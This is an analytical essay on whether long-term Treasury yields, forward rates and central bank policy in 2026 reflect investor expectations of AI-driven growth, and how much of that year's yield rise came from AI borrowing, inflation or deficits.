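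The thirty-year yield can't be used to rule out a 20% chance of a boom starting in ten years, because belief in that chance would add only 0.7 percentage points to the yield, and the post's model was off by 1.2 points at the end of 2022. The yield then rose by about 1.4 points up to August 2026. If AI caused the whole rise, it would correspond to a chance of about one in three. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) cites ING strategists who attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI, and a fifth of 1.4 points would correspond to a chance of about 8%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how much of the rise one attributes to AI.

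Forward rates help because comparing maturities cancels out anything that moves all yields together. A 20% chance of a boom in ten years should put the forward rate for years 10–20 about 2.1 percentage points above the ten-year yield. The gap in August was 0.7 points, which would fit a chance of about 7% if AI caused all of it. AI probably didn't, because investors often want a larger term premium on longer bonds. However, a boom expected in 2028 would raise the ten-year yield and barely change the forward rate for the 2050s, so a low forward rate for the 2050s is not evidence against an early boom.

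All of this also assumes that faster growth raises yields. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appeared on Marginal Revolution, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Anyone who accepts that model can't infer much about AI from low yields.

### Could someone who knew better make money?

Low yields are evidence about AI itself, rather than about investors' beliefs, only if better-informed people can profit by correcting them. In the example, someone who believed in a 50% chance would value a bond that sells for $41 at $20. The post suggests selling such bonds short, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back once yields have risen. A fund of long inflation-linked Treasuries would lose about 60% of its value if yields rose by three points, and Chow and colleagues estimate the potential profit across the whole Treasury market at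 about $1 trillion. They mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against thirty-year government bonds. Anyone who made that bet in January 2023 and held it has been right that real yields would rise, whether or not AI had much to do with the increase.

Some readers of the post doubted that traders had thought about transformative AI. One argued that traders had no probability in mind for it, so prices couldn't reflect one. Chow and colleagues replied that the idea was well known. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected AGI within 6 to 12 years, and Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047. But a commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a massive increase in growth.

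That objection was fair in 2023 but is a poor one now. The ING strategists think AI affects yields mostly through growth expectations, so people in the bond market do discuss it. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) also connects the rise in real yields across major economies to bond sales by AI companies as well as governments. The hedge-fund trader had also doubted that AI would need much borrowing, because software costs almost nothing to copy, but three years later Halperin cited a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had issued to build data centres.

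The trader also said that bond traders don't price in events more than a year or two ahead, even ones they know are coming, because a pandemic or a war could ruin the bet first. Borrowed money makes the wait harder, because a one-percentage-point fall in yields raises the price of the thirty-year bond in the example by about a third, and a short seller who can't put up more collateral then has to buy it back at a loss. Another commenter pointed out that someone at the trading firm Jane Street who wanted to make a bet like this would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

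Halperin points out that shares are claims on profits 10 or 20 years away, so some investors do look that far ahead, but this doesn't show that anyone would hold a losing bond position for that long. The objection that traders look only one or two years ahead is much weaker when applied to forecasts that AI will transform the economy by 2028, because that date is within this period.

### Winnings that come too late

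The most discussed objection is that a winning bet might pay out when money no longer matters. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply from April 2023, imagines a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then, its owner would be either dead or too rich to value the money. Nobody would want to be that last owner, so nobody should buy the machine the day before, and by the same reasoning nobody should buy it on any earlier day. An investor who saw AI coming would instead spend more, but one person's spending doesn't move world interest rates. The reply estimates that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates reacted, which makes rates more "a poll of upper middle class consumers" than a summary of what the best-informed investors think.

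Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, made the same case in a comment on the original post. Suppose an all-knowing being tells a trader that everyone will be dead in 2030. She can profit only if the rest of the market comes to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money, and he thinks it won't. If she trades professionally, she would also be fired if the bet were wrong. Traders usually push prices towards the truth because those who bet correctly on an event collect once everyone sees it happen, but nobody could collect after extinction.

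Chow and colleagues answered that every trade relies on the market eventually correcting its mistake, so the argument would rule out betting against any wrong price. Their answer holds for a boom but not for extinction, where the correction may never come. They conceded that the bet looks worse to someone who expects AI to take over very suddenly and thinks markets are slow to take in new information.

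The argument about the machine applies to a boom only if money becomes worthless overnight, which it doesn't at 30% growth. With $\sigma$ at 1, a dollar is still worth about 59 cents in today's terms after two years of the boom. Bond investors could hardly fail to notice such fast growth for two years, so a trader who had bet on higher yields could collect her winnings while they were still worth having. If she lost her job because of the boom, she would value the winnings more than she does now.

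Someone who borrows can gain without predicting when market prices will adjust. The post imagines a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at a real rate of 0%. Her expected repayment is $5, and she would gain from borrowing at any rate below 100%. In practice, lenders worried about repayment limit how much she can borrow, and if the world survives she must repay all of it. Professional investors also have little reason to estimate the risk. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* observed that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide how much to spend.

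The two sides also disagreed about how well markets predict events in general. Chow and colleagues cite the economist Armen Alchian, who noticed that the shares of lithium producers had risen by 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests became public, when lithium's role was still secret. Yudkowsky cites Covid and the 2008 financial crisis, which some traders predicted without having enough money to move the whole market. Forum users were warning about Covid on 26 January 2020, but US shares began to crash only on 20 February. One commenter defended the market, arguing that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. In all of these cases the truth came out within months or a few years, so they provide little evidence about thirty-year forecasts but are more relevant to a boom that is supposed to start in 2028.

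Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, disagreed with both sides in a comment on the April reply. He knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it, but they bought AI shares because the returns were better. They also liked cheap thirty-year mortgages. They cared about their winnings because they gave some weight to futures in which people still own things after AGI. The reply's author agreed, and said the post had accepted the narrow choice between extinction and shared riches only for the sake of argument. If Shulman is right, growing belief in transformative AI would move the shares of chipmakers and AI companies well before it moved the much larger bond market, and real yields could stay fairly low for some time after well-informed investors had changed their minds.

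## Would AI productivity gains lower or raise central bank interest rates?

A long-term yield depends heavily on the short-term rates investors expect over the life of the bond, and central banks control short-term rates. Anyone who bets on bonds because of AI is also betting on how central banks will respond to it. Some policymakers hope AI will let them cut rates, because cheaper production lowers inflation. Others expect to have to raise rates, because better growth prospects raise the neutral rate. Both could be right, since AI could lower inflation and raise real rates at the same time.

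### Lower inflation and a higher neutral rate

A central bank that wants neither to stimulate the economy nor to restrain it sets its nominal rate at the neutral real rate plus expected inflation. Suppose the neutral rate is 1% and expected inflation is 2.5%, which gives a nominal rate of 3.5%. If AI then lowers expected inflation by half a point, to 2%, and raises the neutral rate by one point, to 2%, the nominal rate rises to 4% despite lower inflation.

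In practice central banks usually respond more than one-for-one to inflation. Economists often describe their behaviour with the Taylor rule:

$$i = r^* + \pi + 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^*) + 0.5\,x$$

Here $i$ is the nominal policy rate, $r^*$ the neutral rate, $\pi$ inflation, $\pi^*$ the inflation target, and $x$ the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. With a 2% target and $x$ at zero, the half-point fall in inflation lowers the policy rate by 0.75 points and the higher neutral rate raises it by one point, a net rise of a quarter of a point. If AI had raised the neutral rate by only half a point, the central bank would have cut the policy rate by a quarter of a point.

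For long bonds, the neutral rate should matter more than the effect of cheaper production on inflation. Investors can expect a central bank with a 2% target to bring inflation back to 2% eventually, so they have little reason to expect cheaper production to lower inflation in the 2040s. The neutral rate has no such target and can stay higher for as long as growth does.

Lower costs may not reduce inflation much at first. If wages rise by 4% a year and output per hour by 2%, the labour cost per unit of output rises by 2%, but if output per hour rises by 3%, that cost rises by only 1%. Firms may keep the saving as profit or pay it out in wages, as Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im (2026) point out in *From AI productivity to disinflation*, a note from the financial company State Street. They cite an estimate that the average US markup over marginal cost rose from about 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016,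 which suggests that some large firms can keep such savings for a while. The recent jump in profits per unit of output is consistent with this. As rivals adopt the same tools, competition should push firms to pass more of the saving on to customers.

### Spending before output

A company building a data centre needs electricians, chips and power now, but the centre adds to output only later. Shareholders may also spend more before the gains arrive. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) gives the example of an investor who buys a boat because her Nvidia shares have gone up. Thiagarajan and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by about 3.2 cents a year. At that rate, a $10 trillion rise in share wealth would add $320 billion a year to spending, or roughly 1% of US output. The effect may be smaller for AI shares,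 because richer households own most of them.

If this spending comes before the extra output, it pushes inflation up. If output improves before people have changed their plans, inflation falls.

Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argued in May 2026 that the right response to faster productivity growth depends on whether people expect it. He compared the surprise case to the mid-1990s and the expected case to 1999, and said, "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise" (Kitco, 2026). By the end of the month, he was also saying that the oil shock from the Iran war made the problem worse (investingLive, 2026). He had been more relaxed a year earlier, when he said at a Stanford conference that he worried a little about AI investment overheating the economy but was optimistic that inflation was on its way back to 2% (SIEPR, 2025).

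The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) presents the model behind Goolsbee's argument. In the model, total factor productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than normal for ten years, and the central bank follows a Taylor rule. The outcome depends on what people expect and on whether the central bank adjusts for changes in the neutral rate.

| Expectations and policy | Inflation | Policy rate during the boom |
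|---|---|---|
| The boom surprises people every year | Falls | About 0.75 points lower |
| People fully expect it, and the central bank tracks the neutral rate | Falls about as much | About 0.5 points higher |
| People fully expect it, and the central bank ignores the neutral rate | Rises for about five years, then falls | Higher still |

In the first case, people always think that growth is about to return to normal, so they have no reason to spend future income early and the neutral rate doesn't change. In the other two, they try to spend some of that future income now, and the neutral rate rises.

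In the second row, everybody expects the boom, but inflation still falls because firms know their costs will come down and keep their prices down in advance. The policy rate rises anyway. In this model, expected gains raise inflation only when the central bank reacts too late, and it then has to raise rates by more than if it had acted at once. Higher policy rates during an AI boom would therefore not show that AI was pushing prices up.

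Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller doubted that expected wealth affects spending so much, arguing that people change their habits slowly and many can't borrow against future income. The Chicago Fed economists added both features to the model, with about a third of households spending all they earn, and the policy rate still rose when people expected the boom. They report that this holds even if 99% of households spend all they earn.

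The 99% result probably reflects the model's assumptions more than the economy. The basic version has no capital and no foreign lending, so savers as a group have nowhere to put extra savings and nobody to borrow from. The interest rate therefore has to settle where they choose to consume their own income each year, however few of them there are. The economists say their main results have the same direction when they add capital. But the basic model leaves out data-centre construction, and its half-point rise is best read as an illustration.

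*From AI productivity to disinflation* also describes work by Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) in which inflation in the surprise case falls at first because firms can produce more. As people spend and invest more, higher demand can eventually outweigh the extra supply. Central banks that cut rates early in an AI boom could therefore end up raising them later.

### Disagreement at the Federal Reserve

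Kevin Warsh had called AI "structurally disinflationary" before President Trump nominated him to chair the Federal Reserve. At his Senate hearing on 21 April 2026, senators of both parties questioned whether that could justify cutting rates. Senator John Kennedy summarised the argument as AI making workers more productive, so that companies don't have to raise prices and rates can come down. Warsh replied that he would not characterise it that way, according to Rev's transcript, *Warsh Confirmation Hearing* (2026). He told Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester that investment in data centres and the like would add perhaps "a few tenths of 1%" to demand, while the increase in what the economy could supply might be "considerably bigger", but added, "We can't bank on that."

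Warsh's comparison leaves out the spending that comes from higher share prices. It also doesn't show which effect would come first or how far the neutral rate would rise. In his prepared remarks, *Opening Statement by Kevin Warsh* (2026), he says "Inflation is a choice" and holds the Federal Reserve responsible for that choice. If he is right, AI can make low inflation easier to achieve, but it can't keep inflation low for decades regardless of what the central bank does.

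By July Warsh was chairman and, according to Klein, described the economy as in a race between efficiency gains and business spending. Klein thinks rates might have to rise even if inflation falls to 2%, to spread the investment boom over more years and keep it from turning into a bubble.

Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, calls himself an optimist about AI but opposes cutting rates in anticipation of its productivity gains. In his May speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026), he reported his staff's estimate of a 25% chance that the US economy was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter. The estimate predates the very strong third quarter. He argued that the Fed could cut later if the gains arrived, but that if it cut first and they didn't, inflation might stay high. He recalled that policymakers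 in the 1970s overestimated productivity growth and let inflation take hold.

Musalem also warned that a premature cut could raise long-term yields, because investors who lost confidence in the 2% target would want compensation for higher inflation. He distinguished lasting productivity gains from temporary ones. If people expect a jump in productivity to slip back, they save part of the extra income and the neutral rate falls, whereas if they expect faster growth to continue, they save less and it rises. The same rise in productivity could therefore justify lower or higher interest rates, depending on how long people expect it to last.

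Inflation led the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in 2026. On 16 September its rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise the policy rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) notes that this was the first increase in more than three years and came as the Iran war continued. In that day's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh called productivity growth strong but estimated inflation at around 3.6%. The committee left the rate unchanged on 28 October, when Warsh said that high-tech investment was leading an acceleration in capital spending and that inflation was still too high. He did not offer AI as a reason for lower rates in either statement.

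Federal Reserve officials' median estimate of the longer-run policy rate has risen by only a tenth of a point since 2025, although Governor Barr has raised his own estimate. The median was 3.1% in June 2026, according to a table by Yardeni Research. Subtracting the 2% inflation target leaves a neutral real rate of about 1.1%. FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate* gives a median of 3.0% throughout 2025 and 4.3% in January 2012.

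It is hard to tell whether the current policy rate is above or below that neutral rate, because the real rate depends on which inflation figure is used. The policy rate is about 3.9%. Subtracting inflation of 3.6% gives a real rate of only 0.3%, well below neutral, but subtracting officials' median forecast of 2.3% for 2027 gives 1.6%, which is above neutral.

The ten-year TIPS yield was 2.90% on 4 December, 1.8 points above officials' estimate of the neutral rate. Either investors expect real short rates to stay far above what officials consider normal, or they want a large premium for holding long bonds, or some of both.

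### Higher rates without the growth

Central banks don't choose the neutral rate. In *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's yearly Jackson Hole conference, Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) treat the long-run real rate as the price that balances the wealth people want to hold with the supply of assets available to them. Those assets include government bonds, buildings, machines and claims on future profits. When people want to hold more wealth than there are assets, they bid up asset prices, and rates fall.

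The newsletter Silicon Continent reports the paper's estimates for the United States from 1950 to 2024. Ageing, inequality and slower growth increased the demand for assets by 415% of GDP, while supply increased by only 31%. The slowdown in productivity growth alone lowered the real rate by 118 basis points. Faster growth would raise the rate, because it makes young workers richer relative to retired people, and the young hold less wealth. AI would also increase the supply of assets through data centres and higher expected profits. The newsletter concludes that if AI reversed the whole slowdown, the real rate would rise by the same 118 basis points. This assumes that faster growth raises the rate as much as slower growth lowered it. The rise could be smaller if AI widens inequality, since the rich save more.

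Government borrowing could also raise the neutral rate in this framework. Auclert and colleagues project that, at current tax and benefit levels, borrowing for pensions and health care will make the supply of assets outgrow demand by 2100. Real rates could therefore rise for decades even if productivity does not improve.

Because capital moves between countries, an American AI boom would also raise real rates in countries where AI had done little. *Silicon Continent* fears that Europe will be in this position, since it was slow to adopt earlier information technology. To keep its debt from growing faster than its economy, a government has to run a primary surplus (revenue minus all spending except interest) of roughly

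$$\text{surplus} = (r - g) \times \text{debt}$$

with the surplus and the debt both measured relative to GDP. If AI raises $r$ and $g$ by one point each, nothing changes. If only $r$ rises, a country with French levels of debt, 113% of GDP, has to find about 1% of GDP every year in higher taxes or lower spending. Italy, at 135%, has to find about 1.3%. The bill would arrive gradually, as old bonds mature and the government replaces them at the new rate.

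The central bank of such a country would need to raise its nominal rate by more than if AI had made production cheaper there. In the example at the start of this section, the neutral rate rose by one point and inflation fell by half a point, so the nominal rate rose by half a point. Without the fall in inflation, it would need to rise by a full point. If the central bank didn't raise its rate that far, investors would move money abroad, the currency would fall and imports would cost more. France and Italy can't make that choice separately, because the European Central Bank sets one rate for the euro area. A rise in French or Italian real yields is therefore poor evidence that investors expect AI to make either country more productive.

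## How much of the 2026 rise in Treasury yields came from AI?

The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.8 percentage points between the start of 2026 and early December. Some analysts attribute part of this rise to AI, which could have raised yields by leading investors to expect faster growth, or by leading companies that are building data centres to sell an unusually large quantity of bonds.

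### The path of yields in 2026

The ten-year yield began the year at 4.19% and fell to 3.97% on 27 February, the last trading day before the Iran war. By 19 May it had reached 4.67%, according to *10Y Treasury Yield in 2026* (2026). On 4 August the Federal Reserve put it at 4.63% and the thirty-year yield at 5.18%. The sharpest rise followed, and at the start of October The News International reported that the ten-year yield had reached 5.34% and the thirty-year 5.69%, the highest in 24 years.

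Those highs were probably reached during the trading day. The Federal Reserve's series uses closing prices, so the official peaks may be slightly lower. The ten-year figure is plausible, because Clark Center Forum's *What is Driving Up Yields?* (2026) also mentions a yield above 5.3% in mid-October. Yields then fell, and the ten-year stood at 5.01% on 4 December, still above the October 2023 high of 4.98%, which The FRED Blog gives as the peak for the five years to May 2026.

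Real yields rose too. The monthly average yield on ten-year TIPS increased every month from May to September, from 2.04% to 2.64% (ALFRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026), and the yield was 2.90% on 4 December. The thirty-year real yield rose from 2.47% at the Treasury's auction on 19 February (MetaTrader, *United States 30-Year Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) Auction*, 2026) to 2.96% on 4 August. The official average for all TIPS with more than ten years left rose similarly over that period, from 2.43% in February (ALFRED, *Treasury Long-Term Average (Over 10 Years), Inflation-Indexed*, 2026) to 2.94%.

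### Four possible causes

Inflation is the most obvious possible cause of the rise in yields. By late September the price of Brent crude had risen about 73% since the start of the year, and economists expected US consumer price inflation to reach 3.6% that month, up from 2.4% in January. These figures come from Deutsche Bank analysts quoted in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026).

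Government deficits are another possible cause. Robertson reports that the US deficit was on course for about 6% of GDP in 2026, or $1.9 trillion, and that central banks no longer buy bonds as they used to. About 80% of the Clark Center Forum's panel of finance experts, weighted by confidence, agreed that worsening fiscal outlooks had contributed substantially to higher yields across advanced economies. Many added that deficits weren't the only cause.

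The remaining two causes are AI companies' borrowing and the growth investors expect from AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025. If these companies succeed, the economy may grow faster, which in standard theory raises real yields.

AI borrowing and AI growth are different signals. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of thirty-year bonds to build a data centre that never attracts customers. Investors needed a slightly higher yield to hold those bonds, so yields rose when the company sold them, regardless of whether the data centre would succeed. The borrowing does show that the company expected to make money, but it may have been wrong, or it may have hoped to take business from a rival, which would do little for national productivity. Investors could also expect a lot of growth from AI companies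 that fund everything from their own profits and never issue a bond.

### What AI bond sales do to Treasury yields

A pension fund that buys a long Alphabet bond has less money left for long Treasuries. The two compete most directly when investors see them as nearly equally safe. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) gives a reason why a dollar of AI debt may affect Treasury yields more than a dollar borrowed by a bank. Banks often use swaps, contracts that exchange fixed interest payments for floating ones, so their borrowing doesn't leave investors with extra long-term interest-rate risk. AI companies keep the fixed rate, so investors have to carry that risk.

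The best direct measurement comes from Leilei Lu and Fan Xia at AMRO, a research office that monitors East and Southeast Asian economies. They took 14 bond issues by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026 and compared the announcement days with other days. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 3.8 basis points more on announcement days. The real yield rose by 3.1 points more and the term premium by 2.5, while breakeven inflation and expected short-term rates didn't change significantly. This pattern looks like the effect of extra bond supply, perhaps with some reassessment of how much investment the AI boom needs.

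The 14 effects would add up to about half a percentage point if they were all permanent, but they probably weren't. Lu and Xia cite research from the Bank for International Settlements suggesting that a deal's effect is short-lived. Their sample also covers almost four years, not just 2026. But investors often know a large deal is coming, so some of the effect may arrive before the announcement. Companies also choose when to sell, and they may prefer days when investors are confident, and that confidence would push yields up anyway.

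The quantities are large enough to take seriously. In the first three quarters of 2026 the five companies issued about $160 billion of dollar bonds, with an average maturity of 16.5 years. That was about a fifth of what the Treasury raised by selling bonds of ten years or longer. (The total of almost $220 billion is higher despite covering fewer months, probably because it includes bonds in other currencies.)

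In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, written for the bond manager PIMCO, Karoui argues that this borrowing explained little of the rise up to late May. The big AI companies had issued more than 30% of new thirty-year corporate bonds in dollars but only 13% of ten-year ones. Investors had responded by demanding a larger premium on those companies' long bonds, as one would expect if the borrowing mainly raised AI companies' financing costs and not the Treasury's. MSCI thinks this larger premium could further weaken the link between AI borrowing and Treasury yields, because AI bonds become a poorer substitute for Treasuries as the gap between their yields widens.

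### Splitting the rise into parts

The simplest method uses breakevens. Between 4 August and 4 December the ten-year nominal yield rose by 0.38 percentage points:

| | 4 August | 4 December | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal yield | 4.63% | 5.01% | +0.38 |
| Real (TIPS) yield | 2.40% | 2.90% | +0.50 |
| Breakeven inflation | 2.23% | 2.11% | −0.12 |

Real yields therefore account for more than the whole increase. Phillips found a similar pattern in the five-year yield, which rose 0.72 points in the month to 25 September, with real yields contributing 0.66 points. He explains that analysts see this kind of rise as a sign of stronger expected growth.

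Higher real yields don't necessarily mean that investors have become more optimistic about growth. An oil shock can also raise them. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight the resulting inflation, they expect higher real short-term rates, so TIPS yields rise while breakevens stay put. This seems to have mattered in September. The market-implied chance of a September rate rise jumped from 35% to 62% after a speech by Warsh at the end of August, and the Fed raised its rate on 16 September.

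Yields at different maturities support this explanation. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, gives figures for 15 October that can be compared with the official figures for August.

| Maturity | 4 August | 15 October | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4.20% | 4.77% | +0.57 |
| Ten years | 4.63% | 5.10% | +0.47 |
| Thirty years | 5.18% | 5.43% | +0.25 |

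The ten-year yield rose by 0.47 points and the thirty-year yield by 0.25, so the forward rate for the last twenty of those thirty years rose by only about 0.14. Investors had mostly changed their expectations for the next few years. A belief that AI would speed up growth in the 2040s, or a growing fear of government debt, should have raised distant rates more. When yields peaked in early October, the forward rate was up by about 0.4 points, but most of that increase disappeared within two weeks.

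Economists use term-structure models to separate expected rates from the term premium, which breakevens can't do. These models summarise the yields of all maturities with a few factors, such as their general level and the gap between long and short yields. They estimate from past data how those factors usually change from month to month, then forecast the short-term rate over the next ten years. The term premium is the ten-year yield minus the average forecast rate.

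Three models are commonly used for Treasuries. Adrian, Crump and Moench (2013) estimate theirs from yields alone. Kim and Wright (2005) add surveys of forecasters' expectations for short-term rates. D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2018) also include TIPS and inflation data, so they can divide the yield into real and inflation parts and allow for the difficulty of trading TIPS.

Term-premium models can give very different answers for the same yield. Short-term rates move slowly, so even thirty years of data contain only a few complete cycles, and a forecast for eight years ahead depends heavily on the level the model assumes rates will return to. If one model has short-term rates averaging 3.5% over the next decade and another has them averaging 4.2%, a 5% yield contains a term premium of 1.5 percentage points in the first and 0.8 in the second. Surveys help to estimate that average, but forecasters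 revise their long-run views slowly and can see bond yields when they answer.

The ten-year yield rose by about 0.51 percentage points between 27 February and late May. Using a model by Christensen and Rudebusch, Karoui attributes 0.38 points of that to expected short-term rates and 0.13 to the term premium. The Kim and Wright estimates, which cover more of the year, show the term premium rising from 0.65 points on 24 April to 0.87 on 6 November (FRED, *Term Premium on a 10 Year Zero Coupon Bond*, 2026). The ten-year yield was near 5% in mid-October and early December. If it was also near 5% in early November, it had risen by roughly 0.7 points since April, and the rise in the term premium explains about a third of that.

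So in both models, expected short-term rates contributed more than the term premium. This is evidence against any account in which the supply of bonds, from the government or from AI companies, did most of the work. It doesn't show that AI growth did the work instead, because each part of the yield has more than one possible cause:

| Cause | Breakeven inflation | Expected real short rates | Term premium |
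|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and energy prices | Rises | Rise if investors expect the Fed to respond | May rise |
| Government deficits | May rise | Rise somewhat | Rises |
| AI companies' borrowing to invest | Little change | Rise somewhat | Rises |
| Expected growth from AI | Little change, or falls | Rise | Little change |

Deficits and AI borrowing look almost identical in this table. Even an accurate term-structure model cannot separate them, because it contains no information about who issued the bonds. Expected growth from AI is also hard to distinguish from an inflation scare that investors trust the Federal Reserve to deal with.

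### Comparing countries

Robertson reported in August that ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were also near their highest in more than a decade. This suggests that AI was not the main cause, since one might expect AI to raise yields mostly in the United States, where most of the large AI companies are. An investor he quotes thinks defence, energy security and infrastructure matter more than AI for European yields. ABN AMRO's *Rising bond yields* also points to government borrowing for defence and the energy transition, and to central banks' smaller role as buyers.

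Foreign yields are a poor control group because an American AI boom would raise them too. Foreign markets also affect US yields. In January, a sell-off in Japanese government bonds pushed up US yields the next day, according to ING's *Rates Spark* (2026). Some moves in foreign yields have purely local causes. ING (2026) noted in June that Dutch pension funds are moving to a system in which they have less need for very long interest-rate contracts. This shift tends to raise long euro rates but is unrelated to AI or deficits.

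### The case for growth

ING's strategists give the most specific estimate. They attribute a fifth of the recent rise in yields to AI, with inflation and deficits as the main factors. They attribute about 70% of AI's contribution to expected productivity growth and about 25% to AI companies' bond sales.

If ING's strategists meant the whole rise of 1.37 percentage points, from February's low of 3.97% to October's high of 5.34%, a fifth of it is 0.27 points, of which 0.19 would come from expected productivity and 0.07 from borrowing. On Chow and colleagues' average estimate, 0.19 points corresponds to growth a little under 0.4 points a year faster for a decade, which would leave the economy about 4% larger than it would otherwise be. If the strategists meant only the rise since early August, these effects are about half as large. Either way, the implied extra growth is typical of an ordinary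 technology boom and far below what transformative AI would bring.

The News International describes no method behind these percentages, so they are best treated as informed judgement. In another note, ING called the link between long-dated real rates and the productivity revolution "seemingly tenuous", though it insisted that the link existed. When the ten-year yield passed 4.65%, ING's analysts thought higher real yields could mean either stronger growth or weaker demand for long bonds, according to Investment Officer's *Treasuries Lose Their Anchor as Real Yields Break Higher*. ING's outlook for 2026 was about right in predicting that the ten-year yield would near 4.5% in the first half, but its forecast of a later fall to around 4.25% was three-quarters of a point too low.

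ING's strategists also note that the ten-year real yield reached 4% in the dot-com years, compared with about 2.9% now, although they say the productivity case is arguably stronger today. The comparison exaggerates the difference because TIPS were new and hard to trade around 2000, and part of that 4% compensated investors for the difficulty of trading them.

Jacob Manoukian, who heads US investment strategy at JPMorgan Private Bank, was more tentative. He suggested in August that the bond market "might be sniffing out" a better productivity cycle (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). He called this the more positive interpretation and did not quantify it. In the same interview, he said AI-related debt could equal half of the Treasury's issuance of interest-paying bonds by the end of the year. Such borrowing would raise yields with or without a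 productivity boom, so his remarks don't strongly favour either explanation.

*Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (Klein, 2026) attributes higher yields to growth more broadly. US incomes and spending were rising by about 7% a year in dollar terms, and Klein thinks a 5% yield looks high only to someone who expects growth and inflation to slow sharply. He thinks rates were low in the 2010s because there were too few good investments for the available savings, and that rearmament, new energy infrastructure and data centres have changed that. When workers and machines are already in full use, the economy can build more of these things only if people consume less, and higher rates encourage them to do so.

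Klein makes a good case that yields of 5% don't require a fiscal crisis to explain them, but his case that AI raised them is weaker. Most of his argument concerns current spending, much of it unrelated to AI, and part of that 7% is inflation. He again concedes that the data did not yet show productivity growing faster. The strong third-quarter figures came later, so they aren't evidence of what bond investors believed in September.

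### The case for fiscal risk

Robin Brooks, an economist who writes about government debt, thinks that investors want a larger premium because US public debt is growing out of control. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) compares how much each part of the economy saves and invests. Companies' investment exceeds their saving by far less than it did in the technology boom around 2000, whereas the government's deficit is large by historical standards. Brooks concludes that if excessive borrowing is pushing up yields, the government is responsible.

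The comparison of sizes is useful, but only something that changed can explain a rise in yields. Analysts at AXA IM, an asset manager, point out that the US deficit had reached 6.9% of GDP in the second quarter, which is not especially high by the standards of the years since the financial crisis. Interest took 16% of government spending, less than in the 1980s. The price of insurance against a US default was falling, which is hard to reconcile with growing alarm about the debt. They think the surge in corporate borrowing is a more plausible cause. Brooks could answer that investors fear inflation more than default, since a government that borrows in its own currency can print money to pay. But then breakevens should have risen, and they fell between August and December.

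His data are also relevant only to AI-related borrowing. They can't rule out that investors expect faster growth from AI, because that expectation could raise yields long before it appears in anyone's accounts.

### Two AI scares

If expectations about AI are keeping Treasury yields high, yields should fall on bad news about AI. Two episodes in autumn 2026 look like natural tests of this, and analysts drew opposite conclusions from them.

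On 15 October the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points and the thirty-year by 10, even though two reports had shown higher inflation than expected, which would normally push yields up. That week the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner had also estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to earn healthy returns, against projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. Yardeni concluded that investors were lowering their growth forecasts, and took this as support for his view that strong growth had caused the earlier rise in yields.

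Yields may have fallen for at least two other reasons. The Clark Center Forum column described that week's move as partly a flight into bonds. Investors may also have expected lenders to become wary of AI companies, which would then sell fewer bonds in competition with Treasuries. In that case, yields fell because of lower expected AI borrowing, whatever investors thought about growth.

AI shares fell sharply in the first week of November, after the midterm elections, as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) called this the perfect natural experiment. Two-year and ten-year yields fell during the week, but the forward rate for the ten years starting in 2036 did not. That Friday's jobs report showed a gain of 165,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected 70,000, and the two-year yield rose by five basis points. Brooks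 thinks it would have risen less if investors had believed that US growth depended on AI. He concluded that fiscal stress, not AI, had driven up long-term yields.

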